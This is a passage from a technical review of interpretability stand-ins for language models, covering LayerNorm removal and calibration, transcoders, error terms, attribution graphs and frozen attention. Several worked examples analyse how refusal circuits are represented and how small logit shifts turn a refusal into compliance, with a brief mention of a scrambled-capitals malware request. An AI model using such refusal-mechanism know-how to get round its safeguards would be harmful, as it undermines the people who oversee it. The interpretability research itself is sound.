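| Medium, no LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| XL, original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| XL, fine-tuned copy | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| XL, no LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but its 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value is almost certainly 0.019. If so, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Medium rose from 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. In XL it rose by only 0.3 points, but that was measured on the filtered Pile, which leaves out the unusual characters that make this model severely overconfident.

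Baroni and colleagues then searched all three versions of Medium for entropy neurons, which they identified by large output weights and an even effect across the logits. The same three neurons ranked highest in each version. Setting them to their average activation raised the loss in the original, had a smaller effect in the fine-tuned copy, and had no effect in the LayerNorm-free model. The LayerNorm-free model therefore still has these neurons, with much the same weights, but they no longer do anything. A researcher who checked the stand-in's weights would find them and might reasonably conclude that confidence control had survived.

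This result weakens Heimersheim's conclusion that treating LayerNorm as linear, as researchers routinely do, "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Heimersheim based this on the low loss of the first LayerNorm-free model, which seemed sensible at the time, but loss was the wrong measurement for finding out whether anything important had changed. Baroni and colleagues have since become more cautious. In 2025 they concluded that LayerNorm could not play a substantial role in language modelling. In the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they claim only that these models can do without it and perform comparably.

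### Why the models became overconfident

Disabling the entropy neurons seems to explain only part of the drop in entropy after LayerNorm is removed. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the top three entropy neurons to their averages lowered entropy by just over 3%, while removing LayerNorm lowered it by about 12%. Some of the difference may come from weaker entropy neurons outside the top three, or from other components that affect $\sigma$. Baroni and colleagues think something else also contributes. They suggest that attention and MLP layers now receive inputs that vary more in size, which might make them worse at representing uncertainty.

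Their results for GPT-2 Small suggest a further cause. When they disabled the top three neurons in the fine-tuned copy, its entropy fell to about the same level as the LayerNorm-free model's, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly as much as before. The LayerNorm-free model was then about as confident as the copy but worse at predicting, so restoring its entropy neurons would probably not have closed the gap.

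Fine-tuning is one likely cause of the loss of calibration. It weakened the entropy neurons even in the copies that kept LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues write that they have no good explanation for this. In XL, the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm has lower entropy than the LayerNorm-free model. If a model's probabilities are calibrated across the whole vocabulary, its average loss equals its average entropy, so a loss above the entropy indicates overconfidence. In XL this excess is 0.146 for the original, 0.182 for the fine-tuned copy and 0.187 for the LayerNorm-free model. By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the increase in overconfidence. ECE doesn't capture this increase because it is calculated only from the model's top choice.

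For Medium, Baroni and colleagues compare entropy and ECE only with the original, so the 12% fall combines the effects of fine-tuning, removing LayerNorm and any effect of the auxiliary term. That term penalises differences in $\sigma$ at the final LayerNorm, and entropy neurons work by creating such differences, so it may have discouraged the model from using these neurons well before the final LayerNorm was removed. The fine-tuned copies did not have this term, and training one with it would show whether it matters.

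Another candidate comes from Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. While the final LayerNorm is in place, lengthening the last vector $h$ has no effect on the logits, so training has no direct reason to lengthen it. Without LayerNorm, longer vectors give larger logits. If the correct token $y$ already leads every other token by a margin $m$, then

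$$\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle\le-(1-p_y)\,m<0$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct token. The negative sign means that a training step makes $h$ longer. The model can lower its loss by becoming more confident in what it already predicts, and Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing. When they trained small models on simple children's stories without a final normalization, the logits grew rapidly. An extra loss term that held $\sigma$ to a fixed target largely stopped the growth. The auxiliary term used by Baroni and colleagues can't do this, because its target is the current batch average, which is free to drift upwards.

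Logit chasing does not have to cause overconfidence, though, because the inequality applies only to tokens that the model gets right. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 if the first token is correct, but raises it from 2.14 to 4.02 if the second is. Over enough text, these effects should balance at roughly the right level of confidence for the fine-tuning text, but not necessarily for other text. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenWebText and took their XL measurements on The Pile, so a level of confidence that suited OpenWebText could easily have been too high for The Pile.

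This would also help explain the smaller change in XL. Medium had 312 steps of fine-tuning after losing its final LayerNorm, while XL had 78, with a peak learning rate one-sixth as high, so XL's logits had much less opportunity to grow. XL's entropy neurons are also weaker, so losing their effect would matter less. Baroni and colleagues report in a blog post that the top three have about a tenth of the strength of those in Small and act in the opposite direction, raising confidence slightly. (The paper's appendix implies the reverse direction, apparently by mistake.) Two models are too few to conclude that the calibration problem goes away with size. The team's 2026 conference slides still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

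Measuring the calibration of models that keep only their final LayerNorm could settle a good part of this. Kanavalau and colleagues made such versions of all four GPT-2 models. They mixed the output of each LayerNorm they were removing with that of a fixed scaling, then gradually shifted the mixture, in all blocks together rather than one at a time, until only the fixed scaling remained. On OpenWebText, the losses are within about 0.02 of those of the fully LayerNorm-free models. XL also has an ordinary loss of 2.53 on the unfiltered Pile, where the version by Baroni and colleagues breaks down. These models keep the route that entropy neurons need, and their final LayerNorm removes the incentive to lengthen $h$. If their calibration matches the originals', removing the final LayerNorm is the main cause of the overconfidence. If they are still overconfident, the cause must lie in the fine-tuning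 or in the internal layers.

Kanavalau and colleagues compare their models by loss, so that question remains open. Still, someone who wants a simpler GPT-2 and cares about its confidence should probably start with the version that keeps the final LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution is not exact in that version, but the source of error is easy to find because only one LayerNorm remains.

### Whether a single temperature could repair it

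The usual remedy for an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. Researchers choose $T$ using held-out text. In a LayerNorm-free model, dividing by such a $T$ is almost the same as choosing a larger $\bar\sigma$ for the final layer, so it doesn't make the model harder to interpret.

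When a stand-in is used as a proxy, it makes more sense to choose the temperature $T$ that brings its probabilities closest to the original model's, for example by minimising KL divergence, than the $T$ that gives the best calibration.

A single temperature can correct the average level of confidence but can't replace a mechanism that responds differently to different tokens. Suppose two kinds of context occur equally often. In the first, the original model's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and its top choice is right 87% of the time. In the second, an entropy neuron halves the logits, and the top choice is right 67% of the time. The original is perfectly calibrated in both. A stand-in with a fixed $\bar\sigma$ gives the top choice a probability of 87% in both. Setting $T$ to about 1.4 lowers this to 77%, which is the correct average. However, the stand-in is now 10 points underconfident in the first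 kind of context and 10 points overconfident in the second.

ECE would not detect this. All the predictions have the same confidence, so they fall into one bin, where average confidence equals average accuracy and the ECE is zero. The researcher would have to measure calibration separately in each kind of context, or compare the two models' entropies token by token. Repeated text would be a good place to start, since the entropy neurons have a large effect there.

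Temperature scaling would not fix the XL model's rare breakdowns either. On some tokens its loss is in the hundreds of thousands or more, and a $T$ large enough to bring those losses down would make every other prediction close to random guessing. Temperature scaling also would not restore the entropy neurons' function. A temperature-corrected stand-in might be good enough to predict how confident GPT-2 will be on average, but not to identify which of its parts make it less confident.

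### Beyond GPT-2

GPT-2 XL is the largest model from which either group removed normalization. Baroni and colleagues began work on Pythia, another family of research models, but ran out of time. Kanavalau and colleagues trained no model larger than 30 million parameters from scratch. None of these is a chat model, so the experiments don't show how far the fine-tuning would also erode refusals.

Removing normalization may also harm calibration in newer models. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by the vector's size, so the mechanism works there too. It is hard to guess how much confidence would change without this mechanism, because the neurons are so weak in GPT-2 XL.

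The mechanism also matters for stand-ins that keep their normalization but treat it as a constant during analysis. A local replacement model, for example, uses the value of $\sigma$ recorded from the original model's run on the same prompt, so its output has the same confidence as the original's, including any contribution from the entropy neurons. But an attribution graph drawn from it has no path through $\sigma$, so it will show those neurons as having almost no influence on the answer.

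## Replacing layers with transcoders

Replacing MLP layers with transcoders, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the rest of the original model unchanged. But transcoders introduce errors, which researchers either let spread through the model or cancel by adding error terms. A figure for agreement with the original model means little unless the reader knows which they did.

### How a transcoder works

Others had proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), were the first to explore it in detail. Their transcoder is itself an MLP with one very wide hidden layer:

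$$z(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and $z$ is the list of feature activations, in which ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to that activation. Training minimises

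$$\mathcal{L}=\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

A transcoder is trained with the SAE loss, including its penalty on active features, but the target is the MLP layer's output instead of the transcoder's own input.

The change of target makes it much easier to trace how features affect each other. Between an SAE feature before an MLP layer and one after it lie thousands of neurons, so the strength of the connection differs from input to input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position is

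$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big)$$

The factor in brackets depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input. Researchers can compare a feature's encoder vector with the model's token embeddings in the same way to see which tokens would directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", all endings of European surnames.

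Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, and found them at least as good as SAEs at the same sparsity. In a blind comparison, they saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But they replaced only one MLP layer at a time, which is an easy test because even a poor transcoder could not have done much harm. In all three models, replacing the chosen layer's output with its average raised the loss by only around 0.1 nats.

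### Choices in building one

The first choice is the width, meaning the number of features. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Mao and colleagues used have 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 times the width of the residual stream in the smallest model and 32 times in the largest. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger CLTs had better reconstruction but less general features. When they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", they found no single feature that was active on all of them.

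Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of active features per token. The penalty in the loss above controls L0 only indirectly. Many builders now use TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The largest CLTs from Ameisen and colleagues had an L0 of 88 for the research model and 235 for Haiku. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later compared many designs in a joint project, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. They advise training with five to ten times as many active features as the final diagram should contain, then pruning the diagram.

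A builder can also add a skip connection, as Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2$$

A plain transcoder with a few dozen active features can change its output in only a few dozen directions at once, while the original layer can change it in many more. A skip transcoder adds a dense linear term. In Pythia 160M, with 32 active features, a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, an SAE by 1.10% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. The skip transcoder's features were just as easy to interpret.

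The benefit of skip connections is less clear for tracing circuits. In the joint project's tests on GPT-2, they lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve the resulting diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skip connections also pass on errors from earlier layers.

The next choice is between a separate transcoder for each layer and a CLT. In a CLT, the features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$ there, but the predicted output of each MLP layer is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

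$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves activations above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together on

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

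where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant. The tanh levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger.

The extra decoders are useful because models often repeat similar features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced them to features in layer 1. This is easier to read, but if the original model really does work in seven steps, the CLT is a less literal copy of it. In the joint project, CLTs generally outperformed per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

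CLTs also require a lot of compute and storage. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on an H100, a data-centre GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. The joint project estimates that saving the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes.

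The training text deserves as much care as the architecture. Ameisen and colleagues used only pretraining data for the 18-layer model, which was itself only pretrained, but a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data for Haiku. Anyone building transcoders for a chat model should probably use a similar mix and check that it contains refusals. The individual training examples are also worth checking. The image model in *DifFRACT* pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the examples for its text transcoders come from padding. Those transcoders had an FVU of at most 0.011, compared with up to 0.30 for the image transcoders. The study attributes the difference to the text layers doing less processing, but padding that is easy to predict could also have contributed.

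### Building a full replacement model, then a local one

To build a full replacement model, a researcher trains transcoders (or a CLT) for every MLP layer and then runs the model like this:

1. Embed the tokens and run the first attention layer as usual.
2. At the MLP layer, compute the feature activations from the current residual stream.
3. Add the predicted output to the stream in place of the MLP layer's output.
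4. Continue to the next layer, with attention and normalization working normally, and repeat.

Errors build up partly because training used only activations from the original model, so the inputs are unfamiliar from the second replaced layer onwards.

A local replacement model avoids this by fixing the errors on a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights, the $\sigma$ in each normalization step, and the output $y$ of each MLP layer at each position.
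2. Feed the original's activations to the transcoders to get their predictions $\hat y$, and store the error terms $e=y-\hat y$.
3. Build a model in which each MLP layer outputs $\hat y+e$, with the recorded attention weights and $\sigma$ as constants.

On that prompt, $\hat y+e$ equals $y$ whatever $\hat y$ is. Suppose a chat model has received a harmful request, and the only candidates for its first word are "I", which would begin a refusal, and "Sure". Before the last MLP layer their logits are 1 and 2. The layer adds 3 and −1, so the final logits are 4 and 1, and the model begins a refusal with a probability of 95%. Here is what happens with three different transcoders for that layer:

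| Transcoder | Its output | Error term | Probability of refusal without the error term | With the error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.7, −0.9 | 0.3, −0.1 | 93% | 95% |
| Poor | 0.5, 0 | 2.5, −1 | 38% | 95% |
| Useless | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 27% | 95% |

Adding the error term makes the stand-in refuse exactly as often as the original, even when no transcoder features are active, so matching refusal rates are not evidence that the features explain the refusals.

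### Attribution graphs and their scores

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of one unit of that activation. With attention and normalization frozen, these effects simply add up, so the edges entering a feature account for its whole input. An error term has edges leading out of it but none leading in, because nothing in the model explains where it came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one edge in 500.

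Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from features and how much from error terms. For both, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Now imagine walking backwards from the output, choosing among the incoming edges at each node with probabilities equal to their scaled weights. The walk has to end at either an input token or an error term. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an input token. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, then

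$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I,\qquad \text{replacement}=\frac{\sum_{s\in\text{tokens}}B_{\text{out},s}}{\sum_{s\in\text{tokens}}B_{\text{out},s}+\sum_{s\in\text{errors}}B_{\text{out},s}}$$

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because losses compound along a path. If an output depends on a chain of five nodes and each gets 10% of its input from an error term, completeness is 90%, but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

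For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these values:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The features of the two stand-ins account for almost the same share of each node's input, so most of the difference in the replacement score probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A loss of 20% at each of 2.3 steps would leave the CLT with 60%, and a loss of 22% at each of 3.7 steps would leave the per-layer transcoders with 40%. Both figures are close to the reported scores.

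Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the graphs were pruned in the same way.

Neither score measures whether the full replacement model gives the right output. The joint project fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A stand-in's outputs can therefore move closer to the original's without it becoming a better explanation of the original, so a builder needs to measure both.

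### Why published agreement figures are not comparable

Published figures for how well a replacement model matches its original range from 50% to nearly 99%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers replaced, corrected and tested:

| Stand-in | Layers replaced | Error terms | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | All MLP layers | None | Varied text, without the easiest tokens | 50% top-1 agreement |
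| Mao and colleagues, Qwen-3 0.6B | All MLP layers | Not stated, probably included | One token after a fixed opening, 150 prompts | 98.7% top-1 agreement |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1 schnell (images) | 32 MLP layers in 16 of 57 blocks | None | 512 image prompts | Mean cosine similarity of 0.78 |

The 50% figure is for the largest CLT, with 10 million features. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from The Pile, excluding books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. Removing the high-confidence tokens lowers the score, because almost any stand-in would get them right. Keeping only correct predictions probably raises it, because the original's mistakes are likely to be harder to match. The figure is a reasonable test of the CLT on moderately difficult tokens, but it doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text.

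Mao and colleagues do not state whether their replacement model included error terms when they measured 98.7% agreement. Two things suggest that it did. The local replacement model they describe elsewhere in the paper has error terms, and the KL divergence was only 0.0004 nats, about one eight-hundredth of what the joint project measured for GPT-2 without them. Predictable prompts would explain some of that difference, but probably not all. A model with error terms should differ from the original only by rounding, which could easily account for two disagreements in 150 prompts.

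If the error terms were included, the figure doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders, even on the kind of prompt the study analysed. This affects one of the study's conclusions. In the 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues found a circuit for deciding whether to add, update or delete a memory, but none for extracting facts or answering from them. They use the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. It can't rule this out if error terms supplied whatever the transcoders missed, because the missing circuits might be in those terms.

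The image model had no such help, but it kept most of its original parts. Its attention layers ran unchanged, as did the last 3 of the 19 blocks that process text and images separately and all 38 blocks that process them together. The resulting pictures kept the original composition, placement of objects and style, but lost fine detail such as textures, small objects and sharp edges. The cosine similarity compares the two models' final images in compressed form and can't be converted into a percentage of matching tokens. An image can also look right despite small errors everywhere, whereas a small change in a language model's logits can change the first word of a response from "I" to "Sure" and turn a refusal into compliance.

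### What the error terms contain

Paulo and colleagues call reconstruction error "dark matter", a term from earlier work on SAEs, because it may contain features that the dictionary missed. Ameisen and colleagues also attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. But missing concepts probably do not explain all of the error. Adding a skip connection to a transcoder removes a good part of the damage to the loss, even though a skip connection is only a linear map and adds no features to the dictionary. Some of a plain transcoder's error is therefore likely to be a dense linear part of the MLP layer's computation that a few active features cannot reproduce.

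These errors are large enough to matter. Reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and 21.7% in the largest for Haiku. In *DifFRACT*'s pruned graphs for image features, earlier features accounted for 46% of the total contribution and error terms for 30%, though the 30% includes some error from cutting off the search early. In the graphs for text features, earlier features accounted for 84%.

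Error terms also tend to be larger on unusual inputs, including many that interest safety researchers. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. The joint project reports the same obstacle in many of its graphs.

A researcher can check how much a behaviour depends on the error terms by deleting them from the local replacement model one layer at a time and seeing whether the behaviour persists. If deleting them stops a refusal, the graph has not explained that refusal, even if the remaining features look sensible.

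### Results from incomplete graphs

A graph with large gaps can still give researchers hypotheses worth testing, and several groups have built tools for this. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library called Circuit Tracer, and EleutherAI released one called Attribute. Goodfire used its own CLTs to study how GPT-2 compares numbers, a circuit that Dunefsky and colleagues had already examined with transcoders. Users have generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the replications reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, with some missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret.

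In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the method to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced "an", and they fed into features that promote "an".

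Only a modest share of the total influence passed through these planning features, so the graph alone would have been weak evidence. Hanna and Ameisen therefore intervened on the features. Setting them to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made it much better on prompts where it had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article. The interventions are evidence of what these features do, but they don't show that the graph contains everything involved in the choice.

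### Replacing features with written descriptions

People who read an attribution graph mostly read the labels on its features, such as "say a sport". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether such descriptions contain enough information to stand in for the features themselves. They trained a skip transcoder for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Then they replaced its encoder as follows:

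1. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, based on texts that activate it.
2. For each new text, Llama 3 8B read each description and predicted how strongly that feature would activate, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A correction rescaled the predictions so that, for each feature, they had the same overall distribution as its true activations.
4. The transcoder's decoder turned the 32 largest values into an output for the layer.

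With the transcoder alone, Pythia predicted text about as well as a version that had completed 25% of its training. When descriptions replaced all the features, it matched a version only 10 to 15% of the way through training. Paulo and Belrose got about the same result by setting the sparse output to zero, so the descriptions had preserved almost nothing of what the features did.

False positives caused most of the trouble. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active, so a predictor that correctly rejects 99% of the inactive ones would still wrongly activate about 330. The real predictor rejected about 80%, so it wrongly activated more than 6,500. The rescaling removed most of these, but it also removed many correct predictions.

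More detailed descriptions or a stronger predictor might do better, and a rough label can still help someone follow a graph for one prompt. But a transcoder can match the original closely even when the labels on its features are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a feature even in simple arithmetic, where they could check every case. Using example texts alone, they thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They expect the many similar features involved in refusal to be much harder to tell apart.

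## Freezing or linearizing attention

Transcoders simplify the MLP layers but leave attention unchanged. Researchers simplify attention in three ways. Some freeze the attention weights at the values they took on one prompt. Some convert the model to "linear attention", a formula that needs less compute but still computes new weights for every prompt. Others train thousands of simpler heads to imitate the original ones. The first two methods are unrelated but easy to confuse, because freezing makes attention a linear function of the residual stream.

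In the original model, a head computes its output at position $i$ as follows:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The query $q_i=W_Qx_i$ comes from the position that receives information, the key $k_j=W_Kx_j$ comes from a position that might supply it, and $d$ is the dimension of both vectors. The softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into weights $a_{ij}$, which form the attention pattern. The query-key (QK) circuit sets these weights, and the output-value (OV) circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies.

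### Freezing the pattern on one prompt

A frozen head uses the same formula with recorded weights $a^*_{ij}$:

$$o_i^{\text{frozen}}=\sum_{j\le i}a^*_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The local replacement model works this way. Because nothing nonlinear remains between one transcoder feature and the next, Ameisen and colleagues can write the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ as a sum over all the routes between them:

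$$w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\text{paths}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big)^{\!\top}\,\pi_n\cdots\pi_2\,\pi_1\,f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}$$

Each step $\pi$ is either the identity, if the information stays in the residual stream, or $a^*_{ij}W_{OV}$, if a head moves it. Hanna and Ameisen describe the resulting direct effects as exact, given the model's attention patterns and normalization. That condition fails when a researcher changes a feature that the attention patterns depend on.

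Suppose a made-up chat model has one attention head and is given the three-token prompt "poison", "recipe", "?". The head's output at the last token is the logit for refusing minus the logit for helping. The three tokens have content values of 4, −4 and 0, and attention scores of 2, 0 and 0. A "danger" feature on "poison" supplies all of that token's score and 1 of its 4 points of content. A researcher removes the feature to see how much the refusal depends on it.

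| | Attention to "poison", "recipe", "?" | Output | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 2.72 | 94% |
| Feature removed, pattern frozen | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 1.93 | 87% |
| Feature removed, original model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.33 | 42% |

The frozen model predicts only about a quarter of the actual drop in the output. The researcher would conclude that the feature hardly matters, even though removing it makes the original model more likely to help than to refuse. If the feature had affected only the attention score and not the content, the frozen model would have predicted no change.

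For a small change in a feature $f$, calculus gives the missing part exactly. Writing $v_j$ for $W_{OV}x_j$,

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial f}=\sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial f}+\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j-o_i)\,\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial f}$$

The frozen model keeps only the left-hand sum. The right-hand sum is small if all the attended tokens carry similar content, because where the head attends then matters little. It is also small when one token gets nearly all the attention, but a larger change can still shift the attention pattern abruptly. Testing with only small changes could therefore make a frozen model look more reliable than it is.

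### What frozen graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't show. Low influence in an attribution graph is therefore weak evidence that a word or feature is unimportant.

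Sometimes the graph misses the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Older methods had already explained this pattern-copying behaviour, called induction, in two-layer models, so the newer method did worse here. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because of the letter B in the question, but not how it picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

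The same gap could easily affect refusals. If a head copies a danger signal from one word of a request to the position where the answer begins, a frozen graph will show the copying. It won't show what a red-teamer would want to know, such as why the head attended to that word or whether placing the word in a harmless sentence would have shifted the attention elsewhere.

Freezing attention patterns can also exaggerate the effect of an intervention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) stopped Haiku from copying "Sally" by editing what certain heads could match on. They had to edit between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Freezing attention would prevent this, so a researcher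 may overestimate the importance of the few heads under study.

The usual faithfulness tests don't measure any of this. When Ameisen and colleagues compared how the local replacement model and the original respond to the same perturbation, they froze attention in the original too. This reasonably isolates the transcoders' errors, but it leaves the effect of freezing unmeasured. They also point out that an intervention with attention frozen is almost certain to confirm the direct edges in a graph. Repeating the intervention with attention free to change would measure the effect of freezing.

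### Tracing a pattern back to its queries and keys

An attention score is much easier to take apart than the pattern it feeds into, because it is just a product of two vectors. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If the query position has features $u_m$ with activations $f_m$, and the key position has features $u_n$ with activations $g_n$, then

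$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_{m,n}f_m\,g_n\,u_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,u_n+\text{terms with biases and errors}\Big)$$

The attention score is a sum of terms called QK attributions, each of which pairs one query feature with one key feature. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, so in practice researchers sort the terms by size and read only the largest.

The researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, and transcoder graphs make that hard. If a model has 32 heads per layer and two features are ten layers apart, information can take any of 32 heads or stay put at each layer, which gives more than a quadrillion combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. Head $h$ then contributes

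$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\cdot\text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t)$$

to the edge, where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions. The price is that the path through each MLP layer is no longer linear, so the explanation may be more specific to the prompt.

On the multiple-choice question, this showed much of what the frozen graph had missed. "Correct answer" features were active on the tokens of option B, 1945, and the important heads matched them with query features representing that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to a wrong option changed Haiku's answer. It remained unclear how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

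Kamath and colleagues also studied how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. The features on "banana" looked much the same in both cases, so the difference lay in which heads carried them. An ordinary attribution graph misses this difference because it adds all the heads together. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side alone changed the "Yes" to a "No".

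QK attributions explain attention scores, but the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others. For any two positions, $\log(a_{ij}/a_{ik})=s_{ij}-s_{ik}$, so subtracting one list of attributions from the other explains why the head attended more to $j$ than to $k$. A long prompt has thousands of positions to compare, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left out the effect of word order, which must matter if a text mentions several aunts.

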